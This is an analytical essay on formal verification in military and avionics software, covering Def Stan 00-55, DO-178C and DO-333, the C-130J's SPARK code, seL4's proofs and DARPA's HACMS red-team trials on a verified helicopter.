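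The second issue of the Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) still called for formal specification and design, along with static analysis (examining code without running it) and testing. The ministry declared it obsolete in April 2005 in favor of a new version of 00-56. Escher Technologies, which sells verification tools, says that under 00-56 analysis should provide the main argument that software is safe, but that the standard gives no detailed guidance on building a software safety case. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, a structured argument that links the claim to its evidence. Suppliers often borrowed civil standards such as DO-178C or kept using the obsolete 00-55.

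*Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) says that useful guidance under 00-56 had "proved elusive" despite several attempts, and that the old standard was still among the most frequently downloaded defense standards. The ministry revived it to make software procurement clearer and more consistent, and a third issue appeared in 2014. Suppliers had objected when the ministry demanded more than they could do, but when it asked for a good argument instead, they had to guess what it would accept. That uncertainty may explain the downloads, which don't show that suppliers had come to like formal methods.

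### Proof against testing on SHOLIS

The SHOLIS project, which King and colleagues describe, is the best evidence on whether the requirements of 00-55 were useful. SHOLIS is a shipboard system that compares sensor readings with the limits for safe helicopter takeoffs and landings and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. The Ministry of Defence paid for it, and Praxis Critical Systems wrote the software as a subcontractor.

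Praxis wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the code in SPARK. SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada that leaves out features that are hard to analyze, such as pointers and recursion. Programmers add annotations that state which data each routine may use and what must hold before and after it runs. The program had about 27,000 lines of Ada and 74,000 lines of annotations. The engineers wrote about 150 proofs for the Z documents, mostly by hand, and these proofs filled 500 pages. For the code, the tools generated about 9,000 proof obligations and proved 6,800 of them automatically. The engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive proof tool.

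The whole project took 19 person-years and revealed 330 faults. King and the same coauthors broke down the effort and faults by phase in an earlier version of the study, published in 1999. The last column of the table is each phase's share of the faults divided by its share of the effort.

| Checking phase | Share of faults | Share of effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Z documents | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
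| Unit tests of individual routines | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

For the same effort, the Z proofs found ten times as many faults as unit testing. They had the advantage of coming first, when there were many faults to find, while most of the code proofs came after substantial testing. The team also did not analyze how serious the faults were. One comparison does account for the order of the phases, because another Praxis team was writing test cases from the same specification, with similar effort, while the provers worked. The provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. King and colleagues think this is because a prover has to understand the specification more deeply. Provers found some of the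 faults only by noticing that a formula, though consistent, did not describe what the system was supposed to do.

Proof and testing also found different kinds of faults. The code proofs found mostly subtle faults that would rarely matter, but they also revealed a path through the program that broke a safety condition. A developer then put the system into a plainly invalid state by pressing a few buttons at the test installation. Unit tests found errors in two critical calculations involving rounding, which SPARK's mathematical model could not handle. Many of the faults found in system validation came from the requirements themselves or from translating them wrongly into Z.

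Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which owned SPARK, and they acknowledge that one commercial project is not an experiment. I still expect early proofs about a specification to be advantageous on other projects, because LOCK's records, kept by a different company using different tools, support the same conclusion. The figures for code proof are much less conclusive. Ladkin (2016) adds in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* that formal techniques have improved since SHOLIS.

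00-55 required the supplier to produce proofs, but the customer inspected none of them and relied on the supplier to judge their quality. Reviewers at Praxis, independent of the development team, checked a sample of the Z proofs and found only typographical errors.

### What DO-178 asks for

The civil authorities took the other approach. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish joint guidance on aircraft software. The 1992 version was DO-178B, and DO-178C followed in late 2011. Manufacturers may propose another way to satisfy the regulations, but they usually follow this guidance. It lists objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements, and software must meet more of them if the consequences of its failure are worse. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, Level B for hazardous failures, Level C for major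 ones and Level D for minor ones. Level E software cannot affect safety and has no objectives to meet.

Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program the tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

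Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and at least one of two wheels is spinning. A single test in which it allows reverse thrust executes every statement. A second test in which it refuses covers both outcomes. MC/DC takes four tests:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Left wheel spinning | Right wheel spinning | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
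| 1 | yes | yes | no | allowed |
| 2 | no | yes | no | refused |
| 3 | yes | no | no | refused |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheel, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheel. If the programmer had mistakenly required both wheels to spin, test 1 would expose the error. But if everyone had forgotten that the engines should also be idling, all four tests would pass. Coverage measures how thorough the tests are, not whether the program is right. The faulty midpoint calculation in binary search contains no decision, so one ordinary test would cover it completely at Level A without revealing the overflow.

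Many objectives at the higher levels require independence, meaning someone other than an item's author must verify it, though that person can be a colleague at the same company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, reviews the evidence but delegates much of this work to approved specialists, many of whom the manufacturer employs. The Orange Book's evaluators were more detached, but there were too few of them and their evaluations took years.

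Verifying avionics software is expensive. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. Amey, in *Correctness by Construction*, repeats a common estimate that Level A software costs five times as much as non-critical software, largely because of the coverage tests. Amey worked for Praxis, which had an interest in making testing look expensive, but manufacturers also had reasons to look for cheaper alternatives.

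### How a proof can replace a test

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. A manufacturer who wanted to use them had to persuade the authorities case by case. When the committees began revising the guidance in 2005, they set up a group for formal methods. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) suggests several reasons for this, including experience at Airbus and growing discomfort with the limits of testing as aircraft software became more complex. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) explains that the committees wanted to change the core document as little as possible, so they put new techniques into supplements. They finished in 2011, three years later than planned.

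The supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets a manufacturer use proof for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many. A typical proof starts from a function contract, which specifies what the function may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. The manufacturer then uses a tool to try to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every permitted input. The tool must be sound, meaning that it never misses a violation of the kind it is meant to rule out.

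Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, because a proof has no test runs to measure. According to Moy and Ledinot, DO-333 replaces it with four activities:

1. **Check that every requirement has a proof.** The manufacturer must also justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
2. **Check that the requirements are complete.** They must specify an output for every possible input, and say under what conditions each output occurs.
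3. **Check the flow of data.** No output may depend on an input that the design doesn't mention.
4. **Look for code that serves no requirement.** People have to do this by review, because any tool practical enough to use would miss some of it.

The second activity is the most interesting because it addresses part of the problem of weak specifications. A contract that doesn't specify what happens when a sensor fails would not pass, but a contract that covers every case and specifies the wrong behavior in one of them would pass. Moy and Ledinot also acknowledge that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement.

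The proof is usually about source code, but the aircraft runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. The manufacturer must therefore show that the translation preserves what it proved, for example by comparing the two versions. It must also still test the software on its actual hardware. This certification scheme is hard to apply to a neural network, because no engineer wrote its numerical weights to satisfy a particular requirement.

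### Unit proof at Airbus

*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, dates Airbus's use of formal verification in avionics development to 2001, before the rules changed. For parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport, Airbus replaced unit tests with what it calls unit proof. An engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract in logic during the design, then writes a routine in C. A proof tool checks the routine against the contract, and the engineer examines whatever the tool could not prove. Airbus still writes high-level requirements in ordinary language and uses testing to check that the parts work together.

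Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even counting the extra analysis of the compiled code. Most of the savings come during maintenance, because the tool can rerun the proof when a routine changes, whereas people have to spend time writing new tests. They give no figures for the savings. Moy worked for AdaCore, which sells SPARK, and one of his coauthors worked for Airbus. I find the claim plausible mainly because Airbus kept using the method on successive aircraft, although no rule required it to.

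Dassault Aviation, the French maker of Falcon business jets, had the narrower aim of showing that abnormal inputs could not push the flight control software outside the conditions it was designed for. Its engineers expressed this as a few hundred assertions about the code. An automatic analyzer proved about 85 percent of them, and the engineers used a second tool for the rest. Dassault could not compare the cost with that of testing, because it had previously relied on engineers' written arguments for this job.

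DO-333 lets the manufacturer choose between proof and testing, so a company will use proof where it expects to save money and rely on testing everywhere else. This also favors companies that already have the staff and tools. But it led a manufacturer to pay for proofs year after year out of its own budget, which 00-55 rarely did.

### How military authorities use civil evidence

Armed forces generally certify their own aircraft. In the United States, the main reference is the Pentagon's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which lists criteria for each part of an aircraft, including its software, and ways to show that the aircraft meets them. The service buying the aircraft selects and adapts the criteria that apply. A manufacturer can offer DO-178 evidence for the software, which saves work when a military aircraft uses civil equipment. DARPA has since funded a program, ARCOS, to automate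 the assessment of such evidence.

Australia's military regulator, DASA, uses much the same reasoning as the civil guidance. It notes in its manual that software that fails under certain conditions will fail every time they recur, so engineers should consider the worst credible consequence of a failure instead of its probability.

A military authority can depart from the civil documents. Civil guidance does not cover releasing weapons, so the armed forces need their own rules. Commanders may also accept a risk for an urgent mission that no regulator would let an airline take with its passengers. Military certification therefore guarantees demand for assurance less reliably than civil certification does, for the same reason that officials' waivers undermined the Orange Book. But a military authority can also demand more than the civil rules do, as Britain did when it bought the C-130J.

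### The C-130J and the claims for SPARK

The C-130J is a modernized version of the Hercules transport, which Lockheed developed with its own money. Britain chose it while Lockheed was still designing the main flight software, and the Ministry of Defence asked for extensive static analysis on top of civil certification. Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*, a sales brochure, says that this led Lockheed to British verification companies, where it found the SPARK programming language. Lockheed adopted the language for software of about 200,000 lines.

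Citing a Lockheed workshop in 2000, the brochure reports that productivity was four times that of earlier comparable programs, and that development cost half as much as is typical even for software that is not safety-critical. It claims another fourfold gain for a later Lockheed aircraft, the C-27J. The brochure doesn't say which earlier programs Lockheed used for the comparison, and the C-27J team reused some of the C-130J code, which would make its productivity look higher. The brochure also reprints a paper by Martin Croxford of Praxis and James Sutton of Lockheed, who credit several decisions, including precise tables of requirements and a modular design. So even if the savings were real, they can't all be attributed to SPARK.

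The ministry also commissioned an outside assessment of the aircraft's software, including programs from many other suppliers, shortly before delivery, according to Granville and Harrison (1998). Two British companies, Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems, each analyzed about half of the Level A and Level B code. QinetiQ, a British defense research company, later published the results as "anomalies" per thousand lines. The one program written in SPARK had four, while the worst program, written in C, had 500.

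In its brochure, Praxis concluded from this work that SPARK code had a tenth of the errors of ordinary Ada, which had a tenth of the errors of C. It also claimed that the analysts found safety-critical errors in code that had passed Level A, and no significant difference between Level A and Level B. The lack of difference would be damaging for DO-178B, because Level A mainly adds the costly MC/DC testing.

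Amey (2004) wrote that the code was "already cleared" to Level A or B. Dewi Daniels, who led one of the teams at Lloyd's Register, disputes this in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019). He says that the schedule forced the analysts to start before most of the code had been tested, so the results don't show whether DO-178B testing works. He accepts that some of the programs may have been through the full process. I would believe Daniels on this point, because he did the analysis. He had also helped to develop SPARK's tools and later worked for Praxis, so he had no obvious reason to play down a result that favored SPARK.

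*Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (Lusty, 2014) quotes an earlier message in which Daniels explains that anomalies ranged from defects affecting flight safety to spelling mistakes in documents. The best C program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program, so the supplier mattered as well as the language. The program with 500 did not match its design, and the design did not match its requirements. Daniels understood that Lockheed then canceled that supplier's contract.

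It is unclear how much proof contributed to SPARK's good result. According to the brochure, Lockheed had used only the simplest form of SPARK analysis, and the proofs came later, but Daniels believes that Lockheed proved the code against its requirements. If the brochure is right, a restricted language and some automatic checks, which cost far less than proofs, accounted for most of the benefit.

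In about 2009, Lusty had to repeat the proofs of the mission computer software for a new release. The developers were still using Ada but no longer kept to the SPARK subset, so he had to write substitute SPARK versions of parts of the program before the tools could analyze it. He found no functional defects, and thought that writing the new software in SPARK from the start would have been quicker. Britain was still paying for verification, but evidently nobody had required the developers to keep the code easy to verify.

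### Paperwork and the safety record

Critics say certification rewards manufacturers for producing documents. DO-178 does require a great many, and most describe how people developed the software, which is only indirect evidence about the software itself. The Common Criteria had a similar emphasis, and the operating systems certified under them were no harder to attack than others.

Defenders of the guidance usually point to its record. Moy and Ledinot say that nobody had died because of a faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. That is remarkable, but it is hard to know how much of the credit belongs to the guidance. Airliners have backup systems and pilots who can take over when a computer malfunctions. Investigators study every serious accident and publish what they find, so manufacturers learn from one another's mistakes. Nearly all manufacturers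 follow the same guidance, so there is no comparable fleet without it. Even a billion flying hours without such a death would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the rate of such deaths was below 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and software may have failed many more times without killing anyone.

The claim also covers only faulty implementation. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down in response to a bad reading from a single sensor. The software did what its requirements called for, so it would have passed both a formal proof against those requirements and tests with full coverage.

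Still, I don't think the comparison with the Common Criteria is entirely fair to aviation. A crash is public, and someone has to explain it, while a customer may never learn that a spy has read its files. Aircraft software also rarely faces an opponent searching for a case that everybody missed. Those conditions make it easier for certifiers to discover that they have been asking for the wrong evidence, though not necessarily before people die.

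## HACMS: verified software on a helicopter

In August 2012 DARPA began High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a research program to test whether formal methods could protect a vehicle from attackers trying to take it over, and not only from the accidents that aviation's certifiers had mostly worried about. Contractors rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter, and then much of the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team, specialists hired to test a system's defenses by attacking it, tried to break into both. At the start the team could crash the helicopter or divert it anywhere, but by the end it could not get out of the parts of the system that the developers had deliberately given it access to.

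The rebuilt mission software ran on the seL4 microkernel, a very small operating-system core that separates programs and controls how they communicate. DARPA dates the "revolution in formal methods practicality" to a 2016 HACMS demonstration, but researchers had finished the proof that made HACMS possible seven years earlier.

### Who paid for seL4

Those researchers worked at NICTA, a government-funded Australian institute that later became part of Data61, a division of the country's national science agency. They finished proving seL4's code correct in 2009. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who each managed HACMS at some point, write in *The HACMS program* (2017) that two existing pieces of verified software, seL4 and CompCert, were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy wrote and proved correct at INRIA, France's national institute for computer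 science. DARPA funded HACMS after researchers elsewhere had shown that proofs about practical software were possible.

The managers also had reason for optimism because the solvers that many proof tools rely on had improved quickly. A solver is a program that looks for values that make a long logical formula true. On the same computer, the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 contest problems, and the best solver of 2011 took 40 seconds.

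DARPA paid for extending seL4 and building on it. The air-vehicle team's final report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), describes a new version of the kernel, with a correctness proof, for ARM processors that support virtualization. Virtualization lets the kernel run a whole operating system, such as Linux, in an isolated compartment. The team also worked on a version for 64-bit Intel processors and on a better analysis of how long the kernel can take to respond. It had started the timing analysis without DARPA's help, and work on confidentiality and on the compiled code was under way before the project began.

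### What the proofs guarantee

The main theorem, functional correctness, connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification sets out what each operation does, the executable specification sets out how, and the C code carries it out. Write B(X) for all the behaviors that description X allows. The researchers proved, with a machine checking every step, that

B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

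The code can therefore never do anything the abstract specification rules out. This excludes the programming errors that attackers most often exploit, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory the program has already freed. For one family of ARM processors, a further proof covers the translation from C into machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. seL4 thus achieved what was intended for the Orange Book's abandoned class A2.

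Proving that the code matches its specification would do little for security if the specification allowed one program to overwrite another. The researchers therefore also proved security properties of the abstract specification and showed that they hold for the code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues, 2018) describes these properties in terms of capabilities. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that refers to an object such as a region of memory or a message channel and lists what its holder may do with that object. A program without the right capability cannot act on the object.

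Suppose component A has a capability to send messages to component B and no other link to it. Authority confinement means A can never gain more access than the system's access policy allows, however long the system runs. Engineers can then reason about a short policy instead of the tens of thousands of objects and capabilities inside a running kernel. Integrity means A cannot change any data that the policy does not let it change. Here, A can alter only itself, B's message buffer and the state of B's thread. Confidentiality means A cannot obtain information about another component without explicit permission. This property holds only if engineers configure the system more restrictively.

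The confidentiality proof covers leaks through data stored in the kernel, but not timing channels. A separate analysis showed that the kernel responds within a millisecond on an older ARM chip. That result does not strictly hold for the newer chips HACMS used, because ARM had stopped publishing the details such an analysis needs.

The kernel also enforces whatever policy engineers give it, including a mistaken one. NICTA's component platform, CAmkES, reduces this risk by generating the configuration from a description of the components and their connections, along with a proof that the configuration matches the description. In 2018 the proof about the program that loads this configuration at startup still covered a precise model of the program, not its code. Klein and colleagues point out that even this is more formal proof than is required at the highest Common Criteria level.

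### What a verified line cost

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Fisher and colleagues report the team's estimate that designing and writing it took two person-years, and that proving it correct took 11 more. The team spent another nine person-years on improving its proof tools. The proof runs to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code.

At 220 working days a year, 11 person-years come to about a quarter of a day per line. Including the tools raises this to almost half a day, which is close to Kleppmann's figure. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the proof cost about $220 per line, or $400 with the tools, compared with $40 for designing and writing the code.

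That pace, two to four lines per working day, is no faster than the two to six lines that verifiers managed in the Orange Book years. The comparison is rough because the proofs covered different things, but it suggests that seL4 succeeded more because its designers kept the kernel small than because people had learned to prove code quickly. Digital's VAX kernel had almost five times as much code. seL4's designers also kept it fast. It passes a message between programs in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel of the same family.

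The effort per line depends heavily on the kind of software being verified. The CompCert compiler and its proof took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a compiler is easier to verify because its specification is short, requiring the machine code to behave as the source code specifies. A compiler also works in separate passes, which engineers can verify one at a time, while the parts of a microkernel depend on one another.

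Many users can share the cost of verifying a microkernel, since every system built on it relies on the same proof, and seL4 has been open source since 2014. But the proof has to be revised when the code changes. The 32-bit Intel version differed from the ARM version in about half of its code, and moving to 64 bits required revising nearly all the specifications and proofs. DARPA paid for some of this work when it funded the Intel version.

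### What DARPA asked for

The air-vehicle team's $18 million came to about $4 million a year. On that team, Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota modeled and analyzed the vehicles' architecture, Galois developed a programming language, NICTA supplied the operating systems and Boeing supplied the helicopter. HACMS as a whole cost more than $18 million, because DARPA also hired the red team and funded a second group, led by the research company HRL, which Trustworthy Systems says applied the same ideas to a robot and a heavy Army truck.

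Each group had one vehicle that all the researchers could study and one that was closer to military use. The air team developed its tools on the open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Little Bird. This protected Boeing's proprietary code and tested whether people who had not invented the tools could use them.

DARPA assumed that attackers would know everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but would have no physical access to it. It concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once. The air team derived its requirements from these assumptions. For example, the vehicle had to execute only well-formed commands from its ground station and follow a set plan if it lost the radio link. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges two gaps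 that no software could close. Anyone can jam a radio, and an attacker who steals a legitimate operator's identity can order anything the operator could, even a crash.

The contractors had to deliver working vehicles at the end of each of three 18-month phases. The red team then judged whether the vehicles still did their job and how hard they were to attack. Whereas the Orange Book's evaluators had examined documents for years, DARPA let its contractors choose their proofs and tested the product, which made it harder to satisfy DARPA with paperwork.

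### Four steps to retrofit the Little Bird

The helicopter had two computers. The flight computer moved the controls and read the sensors. The mission computer communicated with the ground station, managed the camera and passed commands to the flight computer. The mission computer's software, about 87,000 lines of C++, was a single application running on Linux, so an attacker who got into any part of it could reach the rest. Klein and colleagues compare the retrofit to strengthening an old building against earthquakes, and describe it in four steps.

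Boeing first ran the whole application, along with its copy of Linux, in a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, since an attacker who got in would still have had access to everything, but it put the kernel in place for the next step. Boeing had to replace the mission computer's processor, an old Pentium, because it lacked the hardware support needed for virtualization.

Boeing then split the application into partitions that could communicate only through channels the engineers had defined. Narrow channels give an attacker fewer options. More partitions isolate faults better but require passing more messages and rewriting more code. On the Little Bird, the engineers separated the functions that direct the flight from those that run the camera and record data.

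In the third step, the engineers rebuilt the critical parts to run directly on seL4, without Linux. They rewrote the flight-related functions in Ivory, Galois's language for embedded software. They left the camera and data-recorder software largely unchanged, each in its own Linux partition, partly because the project lacked the resources to rewrite it and partly to give the red team somewhere to start. Boeing also added three components. One accepts commands only from an authenticated ground station, another enforces NATO's rules about which station may steer the aircraft and which may only use the camera, and the third is a geofence that keeps the helicopter inside a rectangle on the map.

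The last step was to assess the whole system by asking what would happen if an attacker controlled each component in turn. The developers expected the camera's Linux system to have vulnerabilities. An attacker who took it over could send false data to the mission management software, so that software checks the data it receives. An attacker who controlled the networking component, which is ordinary C code, could alter or add messages, but the authentication component would reject them.

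Two software tools supported this assessment. AGREE uses contracts like Airbus's, but for whole components, and tries to prove that together they imply a guarantee for the whole system. One such guarantee is that the helicopter accepts navigation commands only from a station with authority to steer. AGREE cannot show that a component fulfills its own contract, which takes a separate proof or tests. The other tool, Resolute, builds an assurance case from the architecture model and rebuilds it when the model changes. A written safety case, like the ones suppliers prepared for Britain's Ministry of Defence, can fall out of date unnoticed.

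### Six weeks with the source code

The red team attacked the vehicles once before the contractors changed anything and again at the end of each phase. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team had all the relevant documents and source code and took part in design meetings. The table summarizes the trials.

| Trial | Vehicles | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Quadcopter and helicopter | Source code and documents | Red team took control of both |
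| Phase 1 | Quadcopter | Same, with remote attacks only | No break-in |
| Phase 2 | Quadcopter and helicopter | Also root access to a Linux partition | Red team could not leave the partition |
| Phase 3 | Quadcopter and helicopter | Attacks from non-critical parts on board | No exploitable flaw found in the rebuilt parts |

In the baseline trial, the attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. According to Cofer and colleagues, the attackers compromised the helicopter in less than an hour because of faulty configuration and memory errors in software from other suppliers. DARPA says Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to attack.

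After the first phase, the red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt quadcopter but did not succeed. By then the quadcopter had most of its original functions, but only about 80 percent of its original ability to follow a route by satellite navigation.

In the harder second phase, the red team again had six weeks but also received root (administrator) access in the Linux partition. It could run any program there, as if it had already broken into the camera software. In one test, it attacked the quadcopter from inside this partition during a flight. The attack destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. On the helicopter, too, the red team could not get out of the partition.

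These trials are much better evidence than a certificate based on documents. The attackers were professionals with more information than most real enemies would have, and they had already broken into the original software. Still, six weeks without a break-in cannot show that there is no way in. The red team did not attack the hardware, and it examined only the parts that the contractors had rebuilt.

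### The flight of February 2017

The best-known trial took place on February 9, 2017, at Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona. Boeing and the red team had prepared two attacks. For the first, the red team built a small computer that plugged into the data recorder's USB socket and identified itself as a keyboard. It repeatedly sent commands to fold the camera away, which would end a reconnaissance mission. The attack worked on the original software, but on the rebuilt version the commands stayed in the data recorder's partition and never reached the camera.

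Boeing wrote the other attack itself, to imitate a supplier delivering a tampered camera. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles whatever point the camera is aimed at. The altered software reported a point on a mountain outside the geofence, and the helicopter headed toward it. Before the helicopter crossed the boundary, the geofence took over and made it loiter.

DARPA presents the flight as a sign of extraordinary confidence, because the team was "willing to risk the lives" of two test pilots, but the developers' accounts mention a safety pilot, required by the aviation authorities, who did not need to touch the controls but could switch off the autonomous system and fly the helicopter. Rockwell Collins says this override kept the flight safe whatever changes Boeing made to the mission software. Boeing also considered a demonstration near the ground too risky, so it left out a rebuilt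 component that detects whether the helicopter is on the ground and tested that component in a simulator. The flight showed that the defenses worked in the air and in real time, but its attacks were known in advance, so the six-week trials are better evidence about attacks that nobody had planned for.

In 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and invited attendees to break into it. Nobody succeeded. A conference brings in many attackers with fresh ideas, but they have far less time than the red team had.

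### How much of the software had a proof

DARPA says that the quadcopter team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods", and that a whole program written this way can be assessed with the certainty of a mathematical theorem. Klein and colleagues, who built seL4, say that far from all of the software on the vehicles was based on mathematical models and reasoning, and that formal verification was not ready for that scale.

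The two statements are compatible, because "formal methods" covers tools of very different strength. Fisher and colleagues rank them by effort and by what they guarantee. Complete correctness proofs, like seL4's, are at the top, and type systems are at the bottom. Type systems are rules built into a programming language that automatically prevent certain mistakes, and they can handle any amount of code. For much of the rewritten quadcopter code, the assurance came from Ivory's type system.

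Ivory rules out memory errors, which account for many successful attacks, but it does not ensure that a program does the right thing. For example, it prevents a program from reading past the end of a list by wrapping round to the start, so reading the eleventh item in a list of ten returns the first. The program doesn't crash, but a helicopter could fly to the wrong waypoint. Arithmetic can also overflow in Ivory, as it did in the faulty binary search, so the compiler inserted about 2,500 checks into the quadcopter's code to catch such errors while it ran. The developers hoped to prove one day that these checks would never fail. They had tried a tool that examines a program's possible executions, but it could not handle a program of that size. When the project ended, they had also not finished proving that Ivory's compiler produces memory-safe code.

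Errors also arose from mismatches between tools. Ivory's compiler and the program that generated the code connecting the components each produced a description of the same data structure, but one gave a buffer 300 bytes and the other gave it 67. An Ivory function then wrote 300 zeros into the 67-byte buffer and overwrote the address at which the program should have continued. Ivory is supposed to make such buffer overflows impossible, and the developers found this one because the program crashed. Hardware drivers caused the longest delays on the quadcopter. One faulty driver took at least a person-month to diagnose and repair, and the team finished only two weeks before the Phase 2 demonstration.

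The helicopter's flight computer had less protection than its mission computer. seL4 did not support the flight computer's processor, so Boeing used VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof, and kept the innermost control loop in the original C. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

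That defense relied on the copy of seL4 in the mission computer, which had an Intel Core i7 processor. According to the September 2017 report, the proof for 64-bit Intel processors still had open assumptions in its last step, between the executable specification and the C code. A year later, Klein and colleagues listed only ARM versions as having an up-to-date proof. The kernel that flew in February 2017 therefore almost certainly lacked a complete correctness proof. The quadcopter's mission computer used an ARM chip, and the team proved its version of the kernel correct. However, that proof did not cover the hardware that stops devices such as network cards from writing directly into protected memory.

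This undermines DARPA's statement that the attackers on the helicopter were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. The kernel shared its design and much of its code with a version that had the proof, which is a good reason to trust it more than Linux. But the red team's failure to escape the partition is evidence for the design and careful engineering more than for the theorem. The red team's final report was also more guarded than DARPA's statement. It described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack", to a degree rarely seen even in hardened systems already in use, and reported no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components.

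Even with a finished kernel proof, the argument for the whole vehicle would have been partly informal. Klein and colleagues had theorems about the kernel, its configuration and one of the ways components exchange messages. People had to connect these theorems to the security of the helicopter by ordinary reasoning, as with the camera and the network in the fourth step. Klein and colleagues thought a single theorem for a complete system was feasible but would take more work.

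### What isolation can and cannot enforce

HACMS protected 87,000 lines of mission software without proving most of them correct, and the reason also explains the limits of the method. Imagine the mission computer as a diagram, with a box for each component and an arrow for each permitted channel. Take the requirement that the flight computer receives only authenticated commands. In the diagram, this becomes a statement about routes:

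every path from the radio or the camera to the flight computer passes through the authentication component

An engineer can check this by following the arrows in the diagram. The requirement holds if the kernel allows only the channels shown there and the authentication component works correctly. The argument doesn't depend on what the camera software does, so it would still hold if that software were full of errors, under an attacker's control, or a neural network.

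Many requirements can't be reduced to routes in this way. Whether the helicopter chooses a sensible path, or the camera recognizes the right object, depends on what a component computes. When the helicopter is following the camera, for example, the camera's data has to influence the flight. True and false positions arrive through the same permitted channel, and the kernel can't distinguish them. Boeing therefore needed the geofence, which is a runtime monitor. Such software watches a system in operation and triggers a safe response when a condition is broken. The geofence can catch false data that would take the helicopter outside the rectangle, but a tampered camera could still lead it to the wrong place inside.

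LOCK's mail guard had the same difficulty, because its original proofs covered everything except the software that passed messages between networks. Isolation works best for components that don't need to affect the protected function. The more a component has to influence that function to be useful, the more one has to know about the component itself.

Isolation also doesn't keep an attacked component working. In a demonstration in April 2017, attackers in the quadcopter's Linux partition started a program that copied itself until Linux crashed. The rest of the quadcopter was unaffected, and the operator restarted the camera software within seconds. But the quadcopter had no working camera until then, and a reconnaissance aircraft is of little use without one.

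Klein and colleagues expect diminishing returns when a system's structure changes while it is running, or when a requirement depends on many or very large trusted components. To address this, they propose a library of reusable verified parts, such as file systems, cryptographic components and monitors. Each part would still need its own specification and proof, and someone would have to show that the parts work together.

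They also claim that developers can now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. This is plausible when developers can rely mostly on an existing kernel, but HACMS is weak evidence for it. The $18 million paid for new languages and tools as well as the vehicles. Boeing's engineers, including some from its defense division, did most of the work on the helicopter, but they had what Rockwell Collins calls the "unstinting support" of the researchers who had created the tools. Rebuilding the software after a small change could take more than 20 minutes.

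DARPA paid for the demonstration on Boeing's research helicopter, and the flight did not put verified software into military service. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military agencies would start to require proofs of correctness when inviting bids, and that companies would develop the skills to win those contracts and then apply the skills to civilian products such as pacemakers. HACMS could serve as evidence to those agencies that such a requirement was realistic, but the program gave suppliers no reason to expect one.

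## Moving formal methods from DARPA research into military contracts

Congress responded to HACMS with Section 1657 of the defense authorization act for 2019, which Fisher quotes. It directed the Department of Defense to study formal languages for writing software and "other methods and tools" from programs such as HACMS, but did not order anyone to buy verified software. In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee told the department to write a "comprehensive strategy" for getting DARPA's formal methods into production. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, quotes that direction. Shull, who leads work on software and computing in the Pentagon's research office, was still asking for comments on a draft.

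By then more than nine years had passed since the Little Bird's flight. One explanation for the delay is that the tools were too immature for ordinary contractors until recently. Another is that the department never required contractors to use them. The distinction matters to funders because immature tools call for research funding, while a missing requirement calls for demand from buyers.

### DARPA's programs after HACMS

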